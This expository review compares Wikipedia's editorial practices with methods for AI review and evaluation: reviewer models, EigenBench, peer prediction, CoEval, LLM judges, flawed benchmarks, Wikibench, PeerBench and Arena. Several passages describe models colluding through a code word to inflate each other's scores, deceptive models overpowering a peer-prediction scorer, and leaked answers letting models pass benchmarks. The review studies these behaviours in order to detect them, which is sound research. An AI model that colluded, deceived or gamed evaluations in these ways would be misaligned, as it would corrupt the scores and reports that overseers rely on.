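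A reviewer can help by identifying wrong answers and by giving criticism that leads to a good repair. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, measured these two abilities separately. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite first attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Three models then reviewed the same solutions without an answer key: Gemini itself, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Llama 3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. Whenever a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini read the criticism and had one chance to revise its answer.

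| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Gemini itself | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

Gemini caught the most errors in its own work, but it also rejected 35 per cent of its right answers, while OpenAI's reviewer rejected only 2 per cent of them. When Gemini changed its answer after a rejection, it reached the right answer in 12 of 24 cases with OpenAI's reviewer and 9 of 35 when reviewing itself. With so few cases, this difference could be chance.

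Tanveer concludes that more capable reviewers are mainly better at choosing which answers to reject. The Llama results fit this, since a model that couldn't solve the problems accepted almost every answer. The contrast between Gemini and gpt-oss-20b is harder to interpret, because they come from different companies and the study doesn't separate the effect of that difference from the effect of ability. gpt-oss-20b may have wrongly rejected fewer answers because its mistakes differ from Gemini's, not because it is better at mathematics. A clearer test would compare weaker and stronger reviewers from the same company on more than 100 problems.

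Gemini's low number of spoiled answers is also misleading, because it did not act on 15 of its 18 wrongful rejections. The three times it followed the criticism, it got the answer wrong, in one case changing the correct answer of 17 to 7. If it had followed all 18, its final accuracy would have fallen below 52 per cent.

In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared a pipeline with an open discussion in which all the agents had to approve a shared answer. The open discussion was more accurate overall because correct criticism was more likely to change the answer, even though only 64 per cent of the reviewer's warnings pointed to a real error, compared with 86 per cent in the pipeline.

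Wikipedia gives reviewers more power than this pipeline does. An editor who objects to a sentence can revert it immediately, and the author can't simply ignore the objection. But if AI reviewers could do the same, a reviewer that rejected correct answers as readily as Gemini does would do much more damage. Wikipedia can tolerate some bad reverts because other editors can undo them, so an AI reviewer with this power would need someone to check its reverts too.

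### What editors bring to a talk page

An editor who joins a discussion often has information that the others lack. In the bridge example, one editor settled a point by opening the newspaper report, and the other consulted local histories. The five copies of Qwen2.5-7B in Choi and colleagues' tests had the same training and nothing to consult. One copy may reason better than the rest on a particular attempt, but discussion among the copies won't supply a fact that the model never learned.

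Editors also choose which pages to work on, while a debating agent usually has to answer whatever question it receives. Someone who joins an argument about medieval taxation probably knows more about it than a randomly chosen editor, though she may also have strong opinions. Telling a model that it is a doctor doesn't give it a doctor's experience, although the agents with different roles did slightly better on medical questions.

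In Yoa and colleagues' system, a lead model answers alone and consults other agents only if the probabilities it gives to the words of its answer suggest that it is unsure. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system scored 87.2 per cent on a set of maths problems, compared with 86.4 for a vote among seven answers and 74.8 for ordinary debate. It used less than a tenth as much text as the debate. But about 14 per cent of the answers with the highest confidence were wrong, and the lead model wouldn't have asked for help with those. On Wikipedia, an editor watching a page can object to an edit even when its author is sure of it.

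Debates between AI models normally settle disagreements by a vote after a fixed number of rounds, whereas Wikipedia's editors are supposed to weigh the arguments and can leave a question open. A developer could also mark a question as unresolved if the models still disagree at the end of a debate.

Search and code execution narrow the gap by giving agents information that wasn't in their first answers, as in the earlier drug label example. In Liu and colleagues' version of the update rule, this information would improve the agent's critique. Nilayam and colleagues discuss checking against retrieved documents but tested only debate and self-correction, so their results don't show how much search would help.

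Code helps most when a question can be answered by a calculation or a test. Choi and colleagues asked models to evaluate 100 arithmetic expressions such as *a* + *b* × *c* + *d* − *e* ÷ *f*. After two rounds of debate, the models got 76 right, while a one-line program could have solved them all. In Shu's study of program checking, test results also corrected some of the panel's narrow mistakes.

Tools can introduce new errors that the agents share. If every agent uses the same search engine, they may all read the same incorrect page, and a program based on the wrong formula will confirm the wrong answer. Giving agents different sources would make them more like a group of editors who have read different books. For an article about a drug, one agent could search official labels while another searches clinical trials. Tools are less useful for deciding how much space an article should give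 to a minor controversy, because no search result or calculation settles that.

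## AI models that grade each other without an answer key

No source or calculation can show which of two answers is kinder, or which of two research proposals is more promising. Even when a question has a right answer, it may not be known yet. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to have AI models grade each other and to work out from the grades alone which models did best.

### Giving highly rated models more say

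Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) designed *EigenBench* to measure traits such as kindness, on which reasonable judges can disagree. They start with a set of models, a list of criteria and everyday questions, mostly from Reddit. Two models answer the same question without knowing the criteria. A third model, which isn't told who wrote the answers, comments on each and then picks the better one or declares a tie. It does this twice, with the answers in opposite orders. If it picks a different winner the second time, the comparison counts as a tie.

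A statistical model uses thousands of comparisons to estimate the probability that each judge would pick each model's answer as the best of all. These probabilities form a trust matrix, T, with a row for each judge and a column for each model. Every row adds up to 1. This is an invented matrix for three models.

| Judge | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
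| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If every judge counted equally, B would come first with an average of 0.43, ahead of A with 0.37. EigenBench instead weights each judge by that judge's own score:

A's score = 0.5 × A's score + 0.5 × B's score + 0.1 × C's score.

B and C have similar equations. Together, the equations can be written as t = tT, where t is the list of scores, which add up to 1. There is exactly one solution, even though the scores appear on both sides. A program can find it by starting with equal scores for all the models and applying the equations repeatedly.

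| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After one round | 0.367 | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| After two rounds | 0.420 | 0.403 | 0.177 |
| Final scores | 0.429 | 0.393 | 0.179 |

C does badly in the first round, so its strong preference for B counts for less in the next one, and A overtakes B.

The method comes from EigenTrust, a 2003 algorithm for rating members of peer-to-peer networks. Adler and de Alfaro's reputation system for Wikipedia also gave more weight to revisions by reputable editors.

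### Whether good models are good judges

The weighting helps only if models that score well also judge well. If C were the only competent judge in the example, EigenBench would have demoted the best model because of two poor judges' ratings. Chang and colleagues call this assumption a key premise and accept that whether it holds probably depends on the trait. They expect kind models to be better at recognising kindness, but plainspoken models may be no better at recognising plain speech.

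EigenBench also tested its method on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the models' accuracy gives a true ranking. Each judge saw two models' answers to a question and chose between them without an answer key. The resulting ranking of 15 models put 93 of the 105 pairs in the right order and 12 in the wrong order. That is a Kendall's tau of about 0.77, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

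Most of this success came from telling strong models from weak ones. EigenBench ranked the four weakest models in the right order. Among the five strongest, whose accuracy ranged from 69.8 to 84.0 per cent, it ordered only five of the ten pairs correctly, which is no better than guessing. Kimi K2, the third most accurate model, came eighth. Ten pairs are too few to be sure, but the result is worrying for anyone who wants to compare leading models.

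The test also provides little evidence about the premise, because the judges' weights were too similar. The final scores ranged only from 0.048 to 0.076, so the top judge's opinion counted for about 1.6 times as much as the bottom judge's. A plain average would probably have produced a similar ranking.

Kindness has no true ranking, so the researchers compared the AI judges with seven people, including some of themselves. By their measure, the average distance between two people's ratings was 0.313, the same as between a person's and an AI judge's. However, the average for people includes each person's distance of zero from themselves. Without those zeros it would be about 0.37, so the AI judges were closer to people, on average, than people were to each other. Part of the difference may be noise, because each person made only about 400 comparisons. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't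 test whether kinder models judge better.

### How stable the scores are

EigenBench reports its scores as Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess. A model with an equal share of the total is rated 1500. Models A, B and C in the example would be rated 1544, 1529 and 1392.

The ratings changed noticeably with the questions. On Reddit questions, GPT 4.1 had a kindness rating of 1478 and came third of five models. On questions that volunteers had written for an AI assistant, it fell to 1403 and came last, while Grok 4 rose from 1468 to 1559. Chang and colleagues call the ratings "relatively consistent" across question sets, which seems to understate these changes.

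The wording of the criteria mattered less. Five models each wrote criteria for conservatism from the same ten principles, and no model's rating varied by more than 16 points (one standard deviation) from one version to another. No model appeared to benefit from criteria it had written. Adding two Claude models to a group of four moved the original four models' ratings by at most 23 points, but this put GPT 4.1 ahead of Grok 4.

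The researchers also tested collusion by telling some models to include the word "plebeian" in their answers and to prefer any answer that contained it. They added up to five of these colluders to a group of three ordinary participants. The colluders' ratings rose rapidly as their number grew, while the ordinary participants' ratings relative to each other barely changed. The colluders sometimes ignored their instructions, and Chang and colleagues expect more obedient colluders to dominate once they are a majority.

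Even a minority of colluding models could capture most of the score. Suppose two of ten models collude. The eight honest judges give the pair 20 per cent of their trust, which is its fair share, but the colluders give the pair 95 per cent of theirs. A plain average would award the pair 35 per cent of the total score. Under t = tT it gets 80 per cent, because judges with higher scores count for more, so each gain lets the colluders raise their score again. The group that took over Croatian Wikipedia also used the power it had to gain more.

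EigenBench can include human judges who hold a fixed share of the weight. If they held 20 per cent of the weight and gave the colluding pair its fair share, the pair's score would fall from 80 to 50 per cent, which is a large improvement but still far too high.

### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps predict other participants' answers. Economists developed it to get honest answers from people when nobody could check the answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted it to language models.

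The method uses a separate model, here called the scorer, which doesn't judge whether an answer is good. It estimates how likely another participant's answer is, both before and after reading the answer under evaluation. That answer then earns

log P(other's answer | this answer) − log P(other's answer).

Suppose the scorer initially gives the other participant's answer a probability of 0.5, and raises this to 0.8 after reading the answer under evaluation. The evaluated answer then scores log 0.8 − log 0.5 = 0.47, using natural logarithms. If the probability had fallen to 0.2, the score would have been −0.92. An answer that leaves the probability unchanged scores 0.

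The method compares every participant's answer with the others' in this way and averages the results. Qiu and colleagues argue that a well-informed answer can help predict a less informed one, since someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. A poorly informed answer is much less useful for predicting a better one.

### When honesty earns the most

Suppose two models answer a yes-or-no question. Each is equally likely to believe yes or no, and their beliefs match 80 per cent of the time. The scorer knows these probabilities, and one of the models answers honestly.

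| What the model reports | Chance of a match | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| What it believes | 80% | 0.19 |
| Always "yes" | 50% | −0.22 |
| The opposite of what it believes | 20% | −0.64 |

The honest model scores 0.47 when the answers match and −0.92 when they don't, so its expected score is 0.8 × 0.47 + 0.2 × (−0.92) = 0.19.

Qiu and colleagues give a general theorem, closely based on earlier work. If everyone else is honest, no participant can expect to gain by misreporting its belief. No other stable combination of strategies gives any participant a higher expected score. The result depends on several conditions:

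- All participants and scorers begin with the same view of how likely each combination of answers is.
- The scorers report their probabilities honestly.
- Participants try to raise their scores, for example because developers train them to.
- Participants don't collude.

The researchers consider the shared starting view unrealistic, because models learn from different data. They prove a second theorem that allows views to differ, as long as the differences are limited and everyone's view comes from the same overall population of views. With enough participants and scorers, no one can then expect to gain more than a small amount by being dishonest. The theorem holds if the number of each is at least

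16 × (I + L)/ε × log[(I + L)/ε + K/δ].

Here I is the limit on how much one answer can reveal about another, L is the limit on how far two starting views can differ, and K is the number of possible answers. The largest possible gain from dishonesty is ε, and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. If I and L are both 1, ε is 0.1, K is 4 and δ is 0.05, the formula gives 320 × log 100, or about 1,474 participants and the same number of scorers. Free-form answers would need far more. The main training experiment used four participants and one scorer. Panels that small may still work well, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

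### Retraining a model with a much smaller one

In that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to repair the damage without an answer key. Four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions on 85 subjects. A model with only 0.135 billion parameters scored the answers. The researchers then retrained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score.

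This restored most of the lost accuracy. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary LLM judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

Peer prediction also identified deceptive answers more reliably when the participants were much larger than the scorer. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the scorer. The researchers' explanation is that a weak scorer can't work out the answer itself, so it relies more on the answer it has just read. Honest answers therefore improve its predictions more, and deceptive ones worsen them more.

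Finding correct answers is a different task from finding deceptive ones. In another test, AI models of various sizes answered questions, and the researchers measured how well each method's scores correlated with correctness.

| Size of scorer or judge (billions of parameters) | Peer prediction | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 | −0.16 | 0.24 |

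These correlations are all low, partly because the test compares a continuous score with a right-or-wrong label. The largest judge did best, while peer prediction with a scorer of the same size tended to favour wrong answers. A developer with a capable judge should probably use that judge, and consider peer prediction when the models under evaluation are more capable than any available judge.

### When models share a false belief

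Peer prediction rewards a participant for reporting what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. Suppose four models are asked when a bridge opened. Three believe the wrong year, 1931, and one correctly believes it was 1934. The scorer starts with a probability of 0.5 for each year. After reading an answer, it raises the probability of the year given to 0.8 and lowers the other to 0.2.

Each of the wrong models agrees with two others and disagrees with one, so it averages (0.47 + 0.47 − 0.92)/3, or about 0.01. The right model disagrees with all three and averages −0.92. This is consistent with the honesty theorem, because no model has lied, but training on these scores would push the right model towards 1931.

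A longer answer might do better. If the fourth model explained that many railway histories wrongly give 1931, the scorer could predict the other answers more easily. Qiu and colleagues expect informed participants to have this advantage. But a model has to know about the common mistake to explain it, and the scorer can still predict the three wrong answers well from one another.

The researchers also tested whether peer prediction merely measures how similar an answer is to those of an honest majority. They did this with participants from different model families, and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants. In both cases, weak scorers still helped to identify the deceivers.

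With a scorer of 7 billion parameters, deceptive participants scored higher than honest ones when they made up at least half of a group of four. With a scorer of 0.36 billion parameters, honest participants generally still scored higher, although the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues leave protection against collusion to future research.

These tests involved deception, and shared mistakes may be harder to deal with. Models told to deceive can each invent a different falsehood, and different falsehoods don't predict one another well, but models that learned the same wrong date will all repeat it. The study of more than 350 models found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer.

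Results by subject fit this concern. The correlation between average peer prediction score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. In general knowledge, the subject that depends most on remembered facts, the method tended to give less accurate answers higher scores. Shared false beliefs could cause this, but so could larger differences in the models' starting views. Qiu and colleagues use such differences to explain why the method resists deception less well outside science and mathematics. Their experiments don't distinguish between these two possible causes of the negative correlation.

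### Trusting judges that agree with the panel

*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) describes a system for choosing a model for a particular job when no suitable benchmark exists. A user describes the task, and a model writes new questions for it. Several models answer them, and a panel of models from different companies grades the answers. No candidate can have memorised the questions, because they are new. In one test, a very small model that had memorised 200 public science questions scored 100 per cent on them, while GPT-4o-mini scored 84.5 per cent. On new questions, the small model scored 74 per cent and GPT-4o-mini scored 81 per cent.

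CoEval can combine the grades as

model's score = sum of (question's weight × judge's weight × grade),

adding over all questions and judges. A question gets more weight if the models' grades on it differ widely, since a question that every model answers equally well can't help to rank them. A judge gets more weight if it tends to agree with the rest of the panel. EigenBench, by contrast, weights judges by how well their own answers do.

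The researchers tested this on public science questions with known answers, ranking 13 models from GPT-4o down to a Llama model with about a billion parameters. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each ranking and the true one, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Original panel | With a judge that grades at random |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Weighted judges and questions | 0.95 | 0.95 |

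Weighting only the questions gave 0.94 and weighting only the judges gave 0.92, so the questions contributed slightly more. The models also differed greatly in ability, which makes them easier to rank than models of similar ability.

A random judge is easy to detect because it agrees with no other judge, but judges that share an error are harder to detect because they agree with each other. When five judges with the same systematic error joined four good ones, the five received all the weight and the ranking was reversed. Apartsin and Aperstein rely on choosing judges from different companies to prevent this. Kohli's nine-judge study suggests that this is weak protection, since errors were almost as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company.

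### How many human labels a judge can save

A developer can correct for an AI judge's bias by having experts check a sample of its verdicts. Suppose the judge accepts 80 per cent of a model's 10,000 answers. It also accepts 81 per cent of another 200 answers, but experts find that 75 per cent of those 200 are right. The judge overestimated accuracy by six points on the sample, so the corrected estimate of the model's accuracy is 74 per cent.

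Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much expert effort this can save. The saving depends on the correlation, ρ, between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. If an evaluation needs 1,000 expert labels without a judge, then for the same precision it needs at least

1,000 × (1 − ρ²)

with one, however many answers the judge grades. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number to 750, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 190.

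They then proved that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates. Such a judge can therefore save at most half the labels.

A judge can agree with experts most of the time without being useful. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a judge catches all 10 wrong answers but also rejects 10 right ones. The judge is right about 90 of the answers, although half of its rejections are mistaken. Its verdicts have a correlation of 0.67 with the truth, which reduces the number of labels needed from 1,000 to 556. A judge that accepted all 100 answers would also be right 90 per cent of the time, but it would save no labels.

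Without any correction, a weak judge can reverse a ranking. A judge might answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and five more, for a total of 85, while model B gets the same 80 and 15 more, for a total of 95. If the judge's answers serve as the key, A scores 95 because it shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, and B scores 85 because it shares only five.

Dorner and colleagues found that real savings were often well below the limit. With yes-or-no verdicts, judges saved more than half the labels only when leading models evaluated the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little.

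A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates can save up to three-quarters of the labels, rather than half. The surest way to get such a judge is to choose a task in which checking is much easier than answering. Checking whether a cited source supports a sentence, as Wikipedia's editors depend on doing, is often such a task.

### Judging research papers

Judging research is harder to reduce to a simple check. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025; not the team that studied Community Notes) simulated a conference whose reviewers were all language models. They took 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and had a system of DeepSeek models write 100 more on the same topics. To save money, they had the system predict experimental results instead of running experiments.

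All three reviewing models gave the LLM-written papers higher average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10. The last column compares papers about the risks or limitations of AI with papers that proposed new methods and had the same scores from human reviewers.

| Reviewer | Human-written papers | LLM-written papers | Difference for papers on risks or limitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | −0.48 |
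| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | −0.31 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | −0.48 |

Having an LLM rewrite 40 per cent of the text of a human-written paper, without changing its content, raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94. The acceptance threshold at the simulated conference was 6.

Thirteen people with graduate-level training then compared 15 pairs of papers without knowing which were written by a human and which by an LLM. They preferred the human paper in 56.7 per cent of judgements and the LLM's in 33.3 per cent. But Li and colleagues had chosen the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers favoured the LLM's paper most strongly. Any reviewer's most extreme scores are likely to include some of its worst mistakes, so people might agree with the AI reviewers more often on the other pairs.

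The finding about risks and limitations matters more for panels of judges. Models from three companies showed the same preference, so averaging their scores wouldn't remove it. A system such as CoEval, which treats agreement between judges as a sign of reliability, would count this shared preference in their favor.

### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can recognise promising research before anyone has done it. Ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience in the field, rated 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. They discussed their ratings in pairs and could then revise them. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. That researcher's preference serves as the right answer.

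The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched 60 per cent of these preferences, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. Random guessing would match 50 per cent. No other model did clearly better than chance, though with only 92 pairs each result has a margin of error of about ten points.

These results are evidence against the premise that better performers are better judges, at least for research. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models at doing complex tasks. A panel that gave them extra weight for their general ability would have gained little.

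Some of the models' mistakes had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same set-up as its overall score, Fable 5 was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

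The figure of 77 per cent for human agreement is an estimate. Often no other researcher had rated both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues compared scores from different people. When they used only the 50 pairs in which another researcher had rated both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent. Both figures measure how often researchers agree, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which researchers were right.

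Agreement was this high only because the benchmark left out the harder cases. Before discussion, researchers' preferences matched 53 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. After discussion, they agreed on 68 per cent of judgements made with strong confidence, but on 49 per cent of all judgements. Discussion seems to have helped mainly when researchers were confident in their judgements afterwards.

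## Communities that write and correct the tests for AI

The right answers in *TASTE* are researchers' opinions. Most benchmarks ask questions with firmer answers, but people still wrote the answer keys and may have made mistakes. A crowd could therefore review the tests as well as models' answers.

### Wrong keys, unclear questions and leaked answers

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 5,700 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. They estimate that 6.49 per cent of all MMLU questions contain errors. Some have the wrong answer in the key, some have two right answers or none, and some are unclear, such as a question that refers to an "equation 16" it doesn't include. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions they checked had errors. When they left out the faulty questions, Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth to joint first among ten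 leading models of the time.

Newer and harder tests seem to have more errors. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test that experts in many fields wrote to be difficult for AI. They passed 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain, noting what kind of expert could settle each one. Some corrections concerned wording or worked solutions, so these counts don't show how many answers were wrong. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average after the corrections. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found errors in about 42 per cent of the items it checked in two datasets that test logic.

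In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix problems in real software, and hidden tests check whether each fix works. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of the 500 problems, all of which one OpenAI model often failed. The review found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, or at least 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. Some tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned, so they rejected working fixes.

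The answers had also leaked into training data. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem and its official fix when given only the problem's identification code. A model that has memorized the official fix can even pass an unfair test, because it can use the name that the test requires.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. A separate audit by a commenter on the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. The commenter reported this to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply. On Wikipedia, the same person could have corrected the text or at least tagged it.

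Errors spread when researchers build new tests from old ones. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) found that errors from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, were 1.7 to 5.8 times as common in tests derived from it.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to find bad keys. Their method estimates the chance that a model agrees with the key as

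c + (d − c) / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)]).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance starts near c for very weak models and approaches d for very strong ones. d should be close to 1 if the key is right and close to 0 if it is wrong, because the strongest models should nearly always disagree with a wrong key. Suppose a question has two options, with c = 0.5, a = 1 and b = 0. A strong model with θ = 2 would agree with the key 94 per cent of the time if d is 1, but only 6 per cent of the time if d is 0. Land and Bikel fit both versions to each question and flag those where d = 0 fits better.

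GPT-5.4, combining the opinions of several strong models, judged that 95 per cent of the 200 most suspicious questions had a wrong key. But if strong models share a false belief, the method will flag a correct key as wrong, and the models checking it will make the same mistake. The method is a good way to choose which questions people should look up, but it shouldn't change the key by itself.

### Wikipedia editors write a test

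In *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024), Wikipedia's editors built a test set for the AI models that flag damaging edits on their site. When a patroller opens an edit, a panel appears beside it, where she records whether the edit is damaging, whether its author seems to have meant well, and whether she is unsure. Only she can change this individual label.

Each edit also has a primary label, which represents the community's view. It starts as the first person's label, and any editor may then change it or discuss it on a talk page. The software never sets it by majority vote. Because the individual labels remain visible, users of the dataset can tell an edit that everyone found unclear from one that confident editors disagreed on.

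Twelve editors, each paid up to $150, used Wikibench for a week and labelled 757 edits. After a dispute over an edit that added links to an already overlinked article, they rewrote the definition of "damaging" so that edits that made an article neither better nor worse counted as "not damaging". They also removed edits that only administrators could see, and added a warning that the dataset, in which they had labelled 61 per cent of edits as damaging, wasn't a representative sample.

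Kuo and colleagues compared Wikibench's labels with those from Wikilabels, an older system in which one editor labels each edit alone. The labels differed for 33 of 90 edits. Five other editors then discussed those 33 without seeing either label, and their conclusions matched Wikibench's more often. This is encouraging, although the test was small.

The dataset also reversed the ranking of two models. The Wikimedia Foundation developed Revert-Risk to replace ORES and trained it on past reverts. It had done better than ORES in its developers' tests, which also used past reverts. On the Wikibench data, ORES gave a damaging edit a higher risk score than a harmless one 84 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for Revert-Risk. Revert-Risk flagged one edit that had removed vandalism. It had correctly predicted a revert, because the vandal undid the edit, but the edit was not damaging.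 ORES had an advantage, however, because it was trained on editors' answers to much the same questions as those used in Wikibench.

The editors' agreement is a reasonable answer key here because "damaging" means damaging by Wikipedia's own standards. It would be a weaker key for a factual question such as the date of a battle. Even here, the labels may not be independent. One participant worried that "small guys" would follow well-known editors whose labels they could see.

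### One test's life on PeerBench

Wikibench's data is public, so a developer could train a model on it. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes PeerBench, a system that keeps tests secret while they are in use and publishes them afterwards. A chemist, for example, could write a short test and a program that marks the answers.

1. She submits both, and the server records a hash, a short code that would no longer match if she changed the test or the marking program. The hash doesn't reveal the questions.
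2. Every registered model takes the test once. She stores the answers and scores.
3. The server picks at least three reviewers at random. They see a small part of the test, in a form that is hard to copy, and rate it from −1 to 2. Ratings from reviewers with better reputations count for more.
4. The server calculates how much the test will count towards models' scores.
5. The test joins a pool of fixed size, which the server also uses to score new models.
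6. As new tests arrive, the server retires those with no weight first, then the oldest. It publishes the retired test with the models' answers, the scores and the reviews. Anyone can check it against the hash and report faults, and the server never uses it for scoring again.

The formula in step 4 is

weight = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × min(2, contributor's reputation / 100),

with any negative result counting as 0. If the chemist has a reputation of 100 and her test has an average quality of 1.5, its weight is 1.05 + 0.3 = 1.35. A contributor with a reputation of 200 would get a weight of 0.6 for a test of quality 0. A newcomer with no reputation would need a quality of about 0.86 to match that.

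A reviewer's reputation is the correlation between her ratings and the final ratings of the same tests. This discourages careless reviewing, but if she alone notices a wrong answer in a test's answer key, her low rating will lower her reputation. Reviewers can also see one another's ratings, so they can easily build a reputation by copying.

A prototype is online, but Wohnig and colleagues report no results from it. It lacks some of the protection in their full proposal, where all models would take a new test at the same time in identical sealed environments. The prototype instead scores each model when it arrives, by sending questions to its maker's servers. The company could keep the questions and train its next model on them, as Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge. They also propose that contributors and reviewers put down a deposit and lose it if they cheat, but nobody has shown that this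 would deter a company with a lot to gain from a high score.

### Public votes on AI models

Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, needs no answer key. Visitors ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. A program then finds the ratings that best explain all the votes, using the formula

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400)).

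If A wins 64 per cent of its contests with B, its rating should be about 100 points higher. If B also wins 64 per cent of its contests with C, A should be about 200 points above C and beat it 76 per cent of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly.

When an Arena voter prefers a fluent but wrong answer, others may outvote him, but they can't correct the answer or show him the mistake. Voters also don't have to cite sources.

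*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that Chatbot Arena's ratings favoured large companies. A company could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. The researchers found that Meta had tested 27 private versions shortly before releasing Llama 4, while no academic laboratory had tested any during the period studied. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

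Picking the highest-scoring of several versions can raise a model's rating even if the versions are equally good. Suppose each version's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single version will score its true rating on average, but the best of ten will average about 15 points too high and the best of 27 about 20. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

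LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this difference was within the margin of error. That is true, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from this kind of error. LMArena's better argument is that the advantage shrinks towards zero as new votes accumulate after release. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It also said that any company could test several versions, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025.

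Singh and colleagues' larger estimates are less convincing. In one passage they estimate a gain of about 100 points for ten versions, and in another about 50 points for 20. Both figures come from simulations, and LMArena points out that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary.

Collecting new votes removes the effect of luck on a model's score, but developers can still gain an advantage by learning what voters like. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) together received 29.7 per cent. LMArena said in a statement (reproduced in Willison, 2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

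Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the present rules, which adopt only some of the critics' recommendations.

| What Singh and colleagues recommended | Arena's present rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Companies receive private results and may withdraw a model |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Companies may test several, subject to Arena's capacity |
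| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Arena may retire old or outperformed models, with no quotas |
| Show models more often when their ratings are uncertain | Public models usually have equal chances, with some adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Since September 2025, the leaderboard has also marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after release. This deals fairly well with lucky scores. But Arena still gives companies the conversations from their private tests to help them improve their models, so a company that tests more versions can learn more about the voters.

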